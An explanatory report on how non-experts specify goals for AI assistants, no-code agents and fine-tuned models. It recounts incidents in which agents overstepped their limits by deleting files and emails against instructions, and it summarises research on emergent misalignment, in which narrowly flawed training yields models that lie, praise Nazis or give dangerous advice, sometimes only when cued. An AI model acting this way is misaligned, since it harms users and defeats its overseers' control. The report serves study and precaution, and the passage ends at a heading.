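Nguyen and colleagues' design also left out understanding the model's output, a step the shop owner cannot skip. *I Would Have Written My Code Differently* (Zi, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 32 beginners understood model-written code and found that understanding it was itself a barrier. The owner is better placed, since she can read an email about a refund and see at once that it is wrong. But the assistant may send sixty replies a day, and she will read only a few.

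### What shared assistants contain

*GPTZoo* (2024) catalogued 730,420 custom GPTs within months of their launch. The best recent evidence on how people write and test instructions for such assistants comes from *Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which examined 214 chatbots that 87 educators in higher education had built on a no-code platform during an online course. The researchers also had the chatbots' conversations from February 2025 to July 2026.

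Twenty-seven of the chatbots still used the course's unedited template as their instructions. The other 187 all specified something the bot should do, but only about 71% mentioned at least one limit, usually on accuracy or scope. Another 18% mentioned neither limits nor ethics, and 1.6% addressed confidentiality.

The template included the line "Provide clear and concise responses", and 96% of prompts whose authors wrote no style instruction kept it unchanged. The line is harmless in a bot that answers questions about deadlines, but in a tutor that is supposed to draw out a student's reasoning, it sets a goal that nobody chose and that may work against the teacher's aim.

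Builders repeatedly tested and refined only 14% of the bots. Thirty-six bots reached end users, and Xiao and colleagues found that builders had not tested for 74% of those users' adversarial behaviour (attempts to misuse the bot or get round its rules). Some of this neglect is excusable because the bots were coursework and most never had an outside user. But these builders were educators who had just taken lessons in writing prompts and evaluating answers, so people with no training may well do worse. The study also suggests that the habits seen in 2023 have persisted beyond GPT-3.

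### Four common errors

The first error is to assume context the model doesn't have. The owner knows her couriers are slow, so to her "within 30 days" obviously means 30 days from delivery. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured how often models fill such gaps correctly. They collected 60 plausible requirements for three tasks (explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions), wrote prompts that each stated half of a task's requirements, and checked whether the answers met the other half.

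In 41.1% of cases, the model met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. That share was highest for formatting requirements, at 70.7%, and was 22.9% for conditional requirements, which apply only in some situations. The low rate is a problem for the shop because nearly everything the owner cares about in a refund is conditional, depending on whether the item is faulty, whether the customer has used it, and when it arrived.

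The owner of an assistant can try to write down every requirement, but models tend to follow each one less reliably as the list grows. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 followed a requirement 98.7% of the time on average when it was the only one in the prompt. With 19 requirements, GPT-4o's average fell to 85%, so a typical answer broke almost three of them. Newer models can probably follow longer lists, but the owner still has to keep a long list consistent as she edits it.

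Another error is to draw a general rule from one bad answer. The owner sees a reply she dislikes and adds a sentence that would have prevented it, without considering which other replies the sentence will change. Participants in a study by Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues worked this way, and most people would correct an employee the same way.

People also write rules that conflict and don't say which takes priority. *A Taxonomy of Prompt Defects in LLM Systems* (2025) lists both conflicting and underspecified instructions as defects. A human assistant might point out the conflict, but models often don't. In *Silent Arbitration*, Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026) gave five small and mid-sized models two opposing roles with equal authority. The models acknowledged a conflict in 72% of answers when asked directly whether the roles were compatible, but stated it openly in only 22% when doing an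 ordinary task.

For the buyer and seller pair, the models took the buyer's side in 48% of answers and the seller's in 14%, and many apparent compromises also favoured the buyer. An owner who tells her assistant to take the customer's side and also protect the shop's margins could therefore be giving away more than she realises. She needs to state which rule takes priority. Putting that rule first is unlikely to help much, since the order of the roles had only a small effect. Larger models may be more likely to disclose conflicts, but *ConInstruct* (2025) found that even proprietary models that were good at detecting conflicting constraints usually didn't mention them to the user.

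The last error is to judge success from a single trial. If the assistant mishandles a share p of messages, the probability that n randomly chosen test messages all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. Suppose it gets one message in ten wrong, or about six a day for this shop. A single test will look fine 90% of the time, and ten tests will all look fine 35% of the time. The owner would need 29 tests to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Few people will type 29 messages into a preview window, but she can draw on two years of real emails, and a dozen awkward ones will reveal more than the same number of typical ones.

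### A refund assistant

Suppose the owner's instructions read: "Be friendly and helpful. We give refunds within 30 days. Send anything complicated to me." Three customers write in asking for refunds. The first ordered a pan 36 days ago, but it arrived only last week and is still in its box. The second has a kettle that stopped heating after seven weeks. The third received a casserole dish ten days ago, has cooked with it twice and finds it too heavy.

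All three cases are unclear under the instructions. The 30 days might start with the order or the delivery. A broken kettle might be exempt from the time limit, and a used dish might not qualify for a refund. Any of the three might also count as "complicated".

The owner tries the kettle message first. The assistant politely refuses a refund, which horrifies her, so she adds the instruction "If a customer is unhappy with a product, give them a refund even after 30 days." When she tries the message again, the assistant offers a refund, and she stops testing. Before she added the instruction, the assistant passed cases involving used items to her. But the casserole customer is also unhappy with a product, so the assistant now refunds him without asking her.

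Her first version was underspecified, because several replies fitted it equally well. Her revised version is misspecified for the casserole, because the reply that fits it best is one she doesn't want, and a model that followed instructions more closely would give that reply more reliably.

To write a better version, she first has to make some decisions that she had been putting off. She settles on this:

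> Offer a refund if an item arrived damaged or stopped working within a year of delivery. This rule comes before the others. Customers can also return unused items for a refund if they write to us within 30 days of delivery. If you don't know the delivery date, ask for it. If the customer has used an item and it works properly, explain kindly that we can't refund it. Pass anything else to me, and don't promise the customer an outcome.

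| Customer | First version | After the repair | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unopened pan, ordered 36 days ago, delivered last week | Depends on when the 30 days start | Still unclear | Refund |
| Kettle that failed after seven weeks | Refusal, or passed to the owner | Refund | Refund |
| Casserole dish used twice, delivered ten days ago | Refund, or passed to the owner | Refund | Polite refusal |

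The final version is longer, but most of the added words are facts and decisions. It won't cover every case. Someone will claim that a casserole dish has "stopped working" because food sticks to it, and the owner may want to add another sentence. Before she does, she should test the assistant again with the pan, kettle and original casserole messages.

### When the model changes underneath

Instructions that work now can fail later, even if nobody edits them, because the provider has replaced the model. *AI Assurance* (2026), a paper on testing business systems, describes a prompt as a "behavioural specification" that a new model may interpret differently. For example, the new model may follow some instructions more strictly or read a vague phrase another way.

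Yang and colleagues measured this effect by running the same prompts on successive versions of GPT-4o and Llama 3. Most results stayed the same or improved, but 22.9% got worse. Drops of more than 20% affected 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the rate for stated ones. Between the May and August 2024 versions of GPT-4o, answers became 48% less likely to be easy to skim and 14% less likely to mention customer support when the prompt didn't ask for these features. Someone who liked those features but never wrote them into the prompt would have gotten them less often, without notice.

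These models are old, and the rates for current ones may differ. But a provider can still change a default, whereas a written instruction at least stays in the prompt.

Professional teams find such changes laborious. *Prompt Migration* (2025) reports that the software company Tursio took a couple of months to move its prompts to a new model the first time, but about two weeks once it had a set of tests and a routine for using them. *When the Model Retires* (2026) examined open-source applications whose developers had to replace a model. In 14 of 180 confirmed cases, the software had failed silently; for example, a dog-breed identifier answered "Golden Retriever" every time.

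A custom assistant is unlikely to break in that way, because the platform chooses the replacement model and keeps the service running. But its owner gets no error message when the replies become less suitable, and she may not know the model has changed. This is a practical concern in December 2026 because many authors are moving their instructions to a different product with the retirement of custom GPTs. The easiest precaution is to keep the awkward test messages, with the replies she approved, and run them again after any change.

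### Whether stronger models make careful instructions unnecessary

There is good evidence that current models already understand what their users mean. *Educating future engineers about LLMs* (2026) reports on a workshop in which students wrote prompts for a navigation task on a grid. The share of results free of penalties such as collisions was 18.7% with a model that didn't reason before answering and 55.7% with a reasoning model. The gap is large, though the prompts may account for part of it, since the students gave the weaker model many more step-by-step directions.

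OpenAI has also found some of its own written guidance unnecessary. It once advised models to show their working before answering a hard calculation, but they now learn to do so in training. People writing instructions for custom assistants can probably leave out much of their guidance too. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, models met 65.2% of the requirements taken from existing prompts even when the prompt omitted them.

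But whether refunding a used casserole dish is a mistake depends on what the shop wants, unlike a collision on a grid, which is a mistake whoever wrote the prompt. OpenAI makes a similar distinction when it asks whether advanced AI could work out the right behaviour from a short list of goals. It accepts that intelligence can often replace detailed rules where success is objective, as in mathematics, but not where people have to choose between values. OpenAI has an interest in the answer because it is defending its own rulebook, but the reasoning applies just as well to a shop.

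The three customers show how much a model can infer. A strong model could reasonably guess that the 30 days start at delivery, because many shops work that way, and that a broken kettle deserves different treatment from an unwanted one. It has no such basis for guessing whether the owner would take back the used casserole dish. Some small shops would do so to keep a customer and others can't afford to, and both policies are sensible. Even a better model can only recognise that it doesn't know and ask the owner.

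With stronger models, the owner can therefore leave out "be friendly" and most directions about how to compose an email, and concentrate on the facts, decisions and priorities that only she can supply. OpenAI expects ambiguity to cause more harm as models grow more capable and act more on their own. A wrong guess in a draft takes her a minute to fix, but if the assistant can also access her payment account, the guess costs her the price of the dish.

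## Giving a no-code agent tools and permissions

Besides writing instructions for a no-code agent, the shop owner must decide what starts it, what it can use, whose access rights it has and when it should stop. If she leaves any of these out, the software's default applies.

### Four more parts of the goal

The trigger is the event or schedule that starts the agent, such as a new email or nine o'clock each morning. The tools are the connected services it can use, and each allows certain actions, as a mailbox connection might allow reading, drafting, sending and deleting. The agent's identity is the account whose access rights it uses. If that is the owner's own account, the agent can usually open whatever she can, and its emails go out in her name. The stopping point determines when the agent finishes a task, hands it to a person or shuts down.

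Good instructions make an agent more likely to take only actions its owner would approve, but they don't change which actions its tools and identity make possible. Permissions do change this. If the owner withdraws permission to delete emails, the agent can't delete any, even if a badly worded instruction or a model error would otherwise have led it to. But withdrawing a permission can also block actions the owner wants, because a sensible reply to a supplier and a disastrous one both require permission to send.

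Voloshin (2026), in *Stop treating AI agents like mind readers*, imagines a small jewellery maker who asks an agent to "increase visibility". The agent negotiates commitments with large retailers for more jewellery than she can produce. Voloshin runs a company that sells AI integration, and the case is hypothetical, but it illustrates how an underspecified request can do more harm when an agent has tools. A chatbot without tools would have given her a list of ideas.

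### An agent for supplier emails

Suppose the owner of the kitchenware shop builds an agent to deal with her suppliers. In a form-based tool, she types "Answer supplier emails and keep our orders moving" and fills in a few boxes. Defaults differ between products, so the ones below are only examples.

| Part of the goal | What she chooses | What she inherits | What could happen |
|---|---|---|---|
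| Trigger | New email in the shop's inbox | Any sender counts, and so do automatic replies | The agent answers an out-of-office message, gets another and answers that |
| Tools | Her mailbox and the order spreadsheet | Permission to send, delete and edit | It overwrites a price that she needs for her accounts |
| Identity | "Connect my account" | All her own access rights | It quotes one supplier's prices to another |
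| Approval | Nothing | The agent sends replies without asking | It agrees to a change in an order |
| Stopping point | Nothing | The agent runs until someone switches it off | It still accepts Christmas delivery surcharges in February |

A supplier then writes that the 28 cm pans are out of stock and offers 30 cm pans for £4 more each. The shop has 200 on order. Accepting keeps the order moving, so the agent accepts. The owner now owes an extra £800 for pans that don't fit the lids she sells. She never decided that the agent could agree to new prices, but it was able to because she had connected a mailbox it could send from and left the approval box empty.

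Zapier, which sells such automation tools, describes human oversight as happening at the checkpoints the builder sets. If she sets none, nobody reviews the reply about the pans. A safer version would respond only to addresses on a supplier list and ignore automatic replies. It would use a separate account with a read-only copy of the order sheet, and it would draft, but not send, any message that changes a price, quantity or product. It would hand a conversation to her after two replies, and it would switch itself off at the end of January unless she renewed it.

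These limits reduce the time she saves. If she has to approve forty drafts a week, she may start approving them without reading them, and the checkpoint would then give her little protection.

### What studies of if-then rules have found

The best controlled evidence on how lay people set triggers comes from trigger-action programming, an older and simpler technology. It lets people without programming experience automate a device or online service with rules such as "if it starts raining, turn the lights blue". The best-known service is IFTTT, short for "if this, then that".

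Simple rules cover most of what people want. *Improving Mental Models in IoT End-User Development* (Zancanaro, Gallitto and colleagues, 2022) cites a study in which more than 300 online workers wrote 1,590 programs for a smart home. One trigger and one action were enough for 77.9% of the behaviours. But even a rule with one trigger can be ambiguous.

**Events and states.** An event happens at a moment, such as a door opening, while a state lasts, such as a door being open. *Supporting mental model accuracy in trigger-action programming* (Huang and Cakmak, 2015) reports two user studies on this distinction. People interpreted rules inconsistently and made errors when they wrote rules to produce a particular behaviour.

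Suppose the shop owner writes, "If we have fewer than 20 whisks, order 50 more." The tool checks the stock every hour, and delivery takes five days. If the tool treats the condition as a state, it orders 50 whisks at each of the 120 checks before the first delivery arrives, or 6,000 in all. If it treats the condition as an event, it orders once, when the stock falls from 20 to 19. That is what she wants, unless she had only 12 whisks when she switched the rule on, because the stock was then already below 20 and the tool orders nothing.

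Clearer wording may help people understand rules. Zancanaro and colleagues gave participants eight scenarios, each with a goal and a set of rules, and asked whether the rules would achieve the goal. Participants understood rules that used "when" for events and "while" for states better than rules that used "if" for both.

**Missing reversals.** People also program a change and forget to program its end, for example by turning the lights on at six without a rule to turn them off at midnight. *Analysis of the Susceptibility of Smart Home Programming Interfaces* (Palekar, Fernandes and Roesner, 2019) checked whether eight commercial platforms prevented nine classes of error identified in earlier research. All eight, including Zapier and Microsoft Flow, allowed missing reversals and conflicting rules. The researchers inspected the platforms but tested no users, so the results show which errors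 were possible in January 2019, but not how often people made them.

Two of the platforms blocked rules that made little logical sense, such as those requiring two instantaneous events to coincide. Palekar and colleagues considered omissions much harder to catch. Someone who sets the porch light to turn off at 11pm may have meant "if I am home", but the rule is valid without those words. Software could not detect the omission without information about what the person wanted.

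Two sensible rules can conflict. If one locks the doors at night and another unlocks them when somebody comes home, the household may not know which applies when somebody arrives at 11pm. Yarosh's *87% of People Got This Question about Their Door Lock Wrong!* summarises a study that she and Pamela Zave published in 2017. Participants learned three rules for resolving conflicts between a smart lock's features and then predicted whether the door would be locked. In a scenario where someone has driven home and is still carrying in shopping five minutes later, 87% of participants gave the wrong answer. Nobody answered every question correctly. People tended to assume that the lock would err on the side of staying locked.

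The shop could have a similar problem if the owner built a second agent to cancel any order that didn't match her spreadsheet. The first agent would accept the larger pans, and the second would cancel the order.

People find faulty rules hard to understand even when they are looking for faults. *How Users Interpret Bugs in Trigger-Action Programming* (2019) reports an online study in which 153 participants predicted what ready-made rules would do. Half of the rules contained one of ten kinds of bug, and most kinds made the predictions less accurate.

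Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Helping Users Debug Trigger-Action Programs*, watched 30 people spend a total of 84 hours repairing rules in a simulated smart home. Ten of them worked on five tasks with an ordinary rule editor. Five fully succeeded at the easiest task, which only required changing a time, and no more than two did at each of the others. They misunderstood "if", "while" or "then" in 21 of the 50 sessions, and none of those sessions ended in a correct repair. For example, some added "while the clock is 10pm" to a rule, believing this would make it also run at 10pm, but the addition stopped the rule from running at almost any time.

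Others tried to cancel a bad rule by adding its opposite. When a blind kept opening at night, they added a rule to close it at 10pm, but the first rule could still open it again later. People who write chatbot instructions also tend to add a sentence after each failure, but here the participants could have read the faulty rule and narrowed it.

The other 20 participants used tools that suggested repairs, and they generally did better. When participants misunderstood a rule's wording, they succeeded in 14 of 23 sessions with one tool and 12 of 20 with the other. But Zhang and colleagues recorded 28 and 18 misreadings of text with these tools, compared with one in the ordinary editor. They suspect that people read rules less accurately when they haven't written them. If so, a shop owner may also overlook mistakes in an agent whose steps ChatGPT drafted from her description.

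These error rates probably don't carry over to today's agents. Some participants could program, and a language model can apply common sense that a fixed rule lacks. The agent may well avoid ordering whisks twice, but only if it has access to a record of the first order. Ordinary software usually handles the trigger, so the agent may still start 120 times. It also has no way to tell that the owner wants surcharges to end in January if she hasn't mentioned it.

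### Incidents in which agents exceeded the request

On 4 November 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, used Anthropic's Claude to renumber pages, and it deleted his current syllabus and a year of lecture notes on constitutional law. Two days later, Tom's Hardware reported in *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* that he had recovered the files through Dropbox. He could recover them only because Dropbox kept its version history where Claude couldn't reach it, according to *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026).

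A new research assistant would not take "renumber the pages" to mean "delete the notes", so this was a failure of the system rather than a misspecified goal in Baude's request. The system's access to his files determined how much damage the failure could do. Narrower access might not have been practical, because software that can rewrite a document to change its page numbers can usually also replace it with a blank one. A backup that the agent cannot access is therefore useful for tasks like this.

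Expertise doesn't prevent such failures. In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected an open-source agent called OpenClaw to her email. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete and wait for her approval before acting. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) reports that the same set-up had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was much larger, and her instruction to wait appears to have been lost when the software condensed the material to fit the model's working memory. The agent started deleting emails. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer.

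Yue's instruction was clear, so better wording would probably not have helped. Without permission to delete, the agent could have made suggestions but not deleted anything, and a stop button on her phone would have limited the damage. When she later asked whether the agent remembered her instruction, it replied, "Yes, I remember, and I violated it." This reply is weak evidence of what went wrong, because a model can produce a plausible confession whether or not it had access to the instruction when it acted.

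Some failures have even less to do with the user's words. Cross describes how, in September, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted about 48,000 project files in 103 seconds despite explicit instructions to modify only a test copy. The agent misjudged where the test copy ended because of a Windows junction, a link that makes a folder stored in one place appear in another.

In thousands of test runs by researchers at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon, agents acted outside the authority their users had granted in 19.2% of cases, SmarterArticles reports. The figure does not measure how often lay people grant the wrong authority.

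### Surveys of employee-built agents

It is unclear how many employees have built agents. In September 2026, Clutch, which runs a directory of business-service providers, surveyed more than 1,100 full-time workers. Tilo (2026), in *Employee-built AI agents have access to HR data, report finds*, reports that 64% had tried to build an agent and 95% of those had succeeded, which would be about 61% of all the workers surveyed. Of the builders, 91% said their agents had access to company data, and 74% of employees said they knew exactly which data their agents could reach.

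In Clutch's survey, 49% of employees said an agent had sent something it shouldn't have, and 42% said one had wrongly deleted or modified something. Tilo's article does not give the wording of the questions or explain how Clutch recruited its respondents. The percentages also do not measure how often agents made these mistakes, so someone whose agent sent one stray email in six months counts the same as someone whose agent sends one every day.

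In June, Section's *The AI Proficiency Report* (2026) gave a much lower figure: 13% of workers reported building AI automations. Section, which sells AI training, also found that fewer than 10% of workers could even roughly define an AI agent in their own words. The two surveys used different terms, and their samples may differ, but the gap between 13% and 61% suggests that many of Clutch's respondents were counting something simpler than an agent with its own tools and permissions. The reports of damage are similarly ambiguous, since "modified something" could mean a clumsy edit to a paragraph or a change to a customer's record.

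## Teaching a model by example, and what it learns besides the task

Teaching by example suits people who recognise a good reply more easily than they can explain one. But the shop owner never says which features of her replies matter, and nothing else in the training process identifies them.

### From a file of replies to changed weights

The owner starts with her file of messages and replies. OpenAI's guide *Supervised fine-tuning* sets a minimum of 10 examples and recommends starting with 50 good ones. If those 50 make no difference, OpenAI advises rethinking the task or the prompt before adding more.

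The training software processes the file in small batches. For each batch, it calculates how a small change to each trainable weight would alter the probability of the owner's replies, then adjusts the weights slightly to make those replies more likely. With five examples in a batch, one pass through 50 examples takes ten updates. The software usually doesn't train the model to predict the customer's messages, so the model learns to write like the owner rather than her customers.

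Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, write the objective of the whole process as

θ* = argmax_θ Σ_{(x,y)∈D} log π_θ(y | x).

Here D is the file, θ stands for the model's weights, and π_θ(y | x) is the probability that a model with those weights gives reply y to message x. Maximising this sum is the same as minimising the loss. Because the loss is summed over every token, the formula does not distinguish the point of a reply from a habit of the person who wrote it.

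Suppose each reply ends with a 12-token sentence offering 10% off the next order, and the model initially gives each of those tokens a probability of 0.1. Raising that to 0.95 adds 12 × ln(0.95/0.1), or about 27, to the total log-probability of each reply. The owner cares more about whether the reply says "refund" or "exchange", but raising the probability of that one word from 0.3 to 0.9 adds only ln 3, or about 1.1, which is roughly 25 times less than the gain from learning the discount sentence.

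### Fifty replies that end with a discount

This could easily happen to her. Asked for her 50 best replies, the owner picks the ones she took most trouble over, which she wrote after the shop had lost a parcel or sent out a cracked bowl. She ended every one of them with a discount. At least three rules fit the file:

| New message | "End every reply with a discount" | "Offer a discount to anyone who complains" | "Offer a discount when the shop is at fault" |
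|---|---|---|---|
| A parcel is four days late | Discount | Discount | Discount |
| A customer has scratched a pan with a fork and is annoyed | Discount | Discount | No discount |
| A customer asks whether a lid fits | Discount | No discount | No discount |

The owner meant the third rule. But all 50 messages resemble the late parcel, so the three rules predict the same replies and score equally well on the training objective. Her examples underspecify her goal, as do those in Microsoft's sample file for a sarcastic chatbot. Which rule the model follows will depend on its earlier training and the details of the run, and it may not follow any of them consistently.

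OpenAI advises customers to hold back part of the dataset and test the trained model on it. That will expose a model that has memorised its examples, but not this problem, because the held-back replies end with a discount too. The owner needs messages like the ones about the scratched pan and the lid, with replies that offer no discount. If she adds a few of these to the training file, the first two rules no longer fit the examples, since each gives a very low probability to a reply she has supplied.

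Showing people what their examples have taught a model may not be enough to make them notice such gaps. *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers* (2024) describes a tool that let people train a content filter by labelling examples. In pilot studies with lab members and five non-technical participants, the tool displayed the filter's predictions during labelling. The researchers removed this display because it seemed to confuse people more than it helped. This is very little evidence, but it comes from the people this kind of tool is for.

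### Other faults in a training file

The examples in the discount file are one-sided, and those in much larger files can be too. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) looked for the effects of such data in models from leading developers. Asked "Is 5+8=13?", Claude Haiku 4.5 replied, "No, 5+8=13 is incorrect. The correct answer is 5+8=13." Given a message from a parent who had accidentally locked their son in his room, Claude Opus 4.5 treated it as a riddle. Contradicting false claims and solving riddles are useful behaviours, but some feature of the wording had triggered them in the wrong context.

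The training data for those models is private, so the researchers studied Tülu 3, an open model with public data, and traced many similar failures to patterns in particular datasets. Because they were looking for failures, their results don't measure how often users encounter them. But the results show that specialists with far more than 50 examples also teach patterns they never noticed.

**Inconsistent answers.** Suppose ten customers asked to return something a week late, and the owner agreed seven times and refused three times. If the messages look alike and p is the probability that the trained model agrees, these examples contribute 7 log p + 3 log(1 − p) to the objective. This sum is highest when p is 0.7, so the model will tend to agree about 70% of the time, more or less at random. The owner may have had a good reason for each decision, such as the customer being a regular, but the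 model can learn these reasons only if the training file includes them.

OpenAI suggests historical and logged data as sources of examples. These are inexpensive and realistic, but they also reflect the business's old practices. If the shop extended its returns period from 14 to 30 days last spring and 40 of the 50 relevant replies predate the change, the same arithmetic pushes the model towards 14 days. Correcting the written instructions afterwards doesn't undo that training, so the new instruction conflicts with what the model learned from the examples.

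**Facts the model doesn't have.** When the owner wrote, "Your parcel left on Tuesday," she was looking at the order screen. If the training file contains only the customer's message, the model cannot work out the day. Training can make that reply more likely by getting the model to memorise it, or it can teach the model to name a day more often when customers ask about parcels, which will produce invented dates. Including the order record with the message would let the model read the date from the record.

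**No examples of asking or declining.** Her best replies are mostly the last in a conversation, after she had asked for an order number or a photo of the damage. A file of final answers teaches the model to answer at once. She should include some of those earlier emails, along with a few in which she politely said no. (Whether training on harmless answers also weakens a model's refusal of harmful requests is a separate question.)

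In all these cases, the model reproduces something in the file. Researchers have also found that a narrow set of flawed examples can produce bad behaviour that does not appear in the file.

### The insecure-code experiment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each paired with an answer containing a security vulnerability that the user hadn't requested and the answer didn't mention. The trained model wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also behaved badly in conversations unrelated to programming. The researchers named this effect emergent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) lists praise for Nazis, lies about factual questions and dangerous medical advice among the results.

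*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarises two controls. Training on secure code didn't produce the effect, so fine-tuning on code was not enough to cause it. Training on insecure code that users had requested for educational purposes didn't produce it either. The answers were still insecure, but the request gave an innocent reason for them. The effect seemed to depend on what the examples implied about whoever was answering.

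The second control now looks less convincing, because Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the educational dataset and found significant misalignment when the test questions contained cues from the training prompts.

The size of the original effect depends heavily on the questions asked. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions that the researchers had selected for interesting behaviour, and 6% of the time on 48 questions they had registered in advance. A shop owner who tried a few ordinary questions would probably see nothing wrong.

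### Wrong advice in other fields

The effect also appears outside code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. They gave each question a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. GPT-4o became broadly misaligned after training on wrong answers in any of the fields, but not after training on correct ones. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

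Subtly wrong answers had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong ones, partly because models trained on the obvious errors gave more absurd answers, which the researchers counted separately. Subtle errors are also harder to spot, so someone skimming a file for mistakes is more likely to miss them.

In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice gave misaligned answers to 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of prompts outside those fields. Such figures are hard to compare between papers because they depend on the scoring method. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, scored the same answers with different judge models and cut-offs and got misalignment rates from 3.7% to 12.9%. Emergent misalignment can also follow reward hacking in reinforcement fine-tuning.

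### Why narrow errors might spread

Wang and colleagues' explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text, including malicious ones. Fine-tuning on bad advice could strengthen its imitation of a character who gives bad advice, because imitating that character makes the answers in the fine-tuning data more probable. The model would then also show more of the character's other habits.

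Suppose one writer in 1,000 is malicious, and that malicious writers give dangerous advice in half their answers, compared with 1% for honest writers. Each dangerous answer from an unknown writer then multiplies the odds of malice by 50. After three, odds of 999 to 1 against malice become about 125 to 1 in favour. Training does not literally perform this calculation, but the example shows how a run of similar bad answers could point to a general character. The same reasoning also fits the educational control, since an honest teacher would write flawed code on request.

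The OpenAI team also examined the model's internal activity using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks this activity into features. They found one feature that was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models suppressed such answers. This is better evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the feature directly and observed the effect on behaviour.

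*Re-Emergent Misalignment* proposes instead that narrow training wears away the good behaviour that the developer's earlier training had added. Schreiber and Goldstein found some support for this, since models that started out better aligned tended to deteriorate more. But Wang and colleagues found that a version of GPT-4o that had never had refusal training became about as misaligned as the ordinary version, so losing the effects of that training cannot be the whole cause.

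In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute the idea that the model switches to an evil character. They measured how close 822 real user prompts were to the flawed training data in the model's internal representation before fine-tuning. The closer a prompt was, the worse the fine-tuned model tended to answer it, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and bad behaviour across 12 combinations of model and dataset. When they instead instructed a model to play an evil character, this pattern did not appear.

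Li and colleagues rewrote the same content as either advice or code, and the change in format alone cut misalignment by an average of 52.5%. They also found that the internal change from bad medical advice closely resembled the one from bad financial advice, but not the one from insecure code.

These explanations overlap more than their titles suggest. For example, a model could learn to imitate a bad adviser mainly in situations that resemble the training examples. For a customer fine-tuning a model, this resemblance is the most useful part of the explanations because it helps predict where problems will appear. If a shop's training file contains bad advice about pans, the damage is most likely to appear in the model's other advice to shoppers, which is its main job.

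### How many flawed examples it takes

The number of bad examples and their share of the file have different effects. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) trained models on 5,900 examples of bad advice about careers, cars or education. A random 5% of the career examples, or about 295, produced the same misalignment rate as the full set. In a single pass, 1%, or 59 examples, had little effect. But when the researchers repeated the examples to keep the amount of training constant, the most influential 1% recovered most of the effect. A 50-example file may therefore be large enough to cause trouble, particularly if the owner trains on it many times.

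Some bad examples contribute much more to misalignment than others. Training on the full career dataset produced a misalignment rate of about 45%. Removing the most influential fifth of the examples lowered the rate to 40%, while removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%. The most influential examples also differed between models, so a customer couldn't rely on a list of them made for another model.

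Those files contained nothing but bad advice. Wang and colleagues kept the size at 6,000 examples but mixed good answers with bad. Mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health answers were subtly wrong, while for code the share had to reach 75%. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trained two small models on three kinds of bad advice, with ordinary chat making up half of each file. Five of the six models showed negligible misalignment, and the sixth, trained on risky financial advice, gave misaligned answers 18% of the time.

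Adding good examples to the training file may hide misalignment instead of preventing it. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and helpful chat. Even when 90% of the file was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4% of the time. But when they asked for answers formatted as a Python string, which resembled the training examples, the rate was 22.3% with only 20% insecure code. They still saw some misalignment with 5% insecure code.

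The same pattern appeared with recipes. One training file contained 80% normal recipes and 20% fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient. The trained model gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. If the shop's worst replies were all about pressure cookers, a test about teapots could miss the misalignment.

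Similar doubts apply to attempts to repair misaligned models. Wang and colleagues trained their misaligned GPT-4o on about 120 examples of secure code, and misaligned answers almost disappeared. But Dubiński and colleagues found that code-related cues could still trigger misaligned answers after training on 10,000 good chat examples. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples also seemed to fix a model immediately, but differences in answer length largely explained the result. Once the researchers had evened out the lengths, they could shift models back and forth between good and bad behaviour.

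### Differences between models

Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on insecure code. Only two very large models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became misaligned in both of their training runs, and three others did so in one. In most affected runs, misalignment appeared after the model had already learned the task. Stopping at the last safe point kept an average of 93% of the task performance, so fewer passes through the data may be an easy precaution. However, the researchers found that point by comparing each model with a copy trained on secure code, which few customers will do.

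Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tested eight open models on 13 flawed datasets. They measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery, outside the field of the training data. For each kind, they compared the rate before training, r, with the rate afterwards, r′, using

Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r).

This is the model's deterioration as a share of the most it could have deteriorated from its starting point. A rise from 20% to 60%, for example, gives 0.5. The average was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B and 0.306 for Llama-3.3-70B, which Microsoft's customers can fine-tune. It was 0.079 for Gemma-4-31B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B.

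Unlike Schreiber and Goldstein, they found no clear relationship with size. The two newest models did best, which is encouraging, but developers may not have solved the problem. The training method left much of Qwen3.8-27B's unusual architecture untouched, which could explain its result. Ministral also lost general ability, so some of its bad answers may have been mere mistakes. Each pair of model and dataset had only one training run, so small differences in the ranking mean little.

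### Whether ordinary customers should worry

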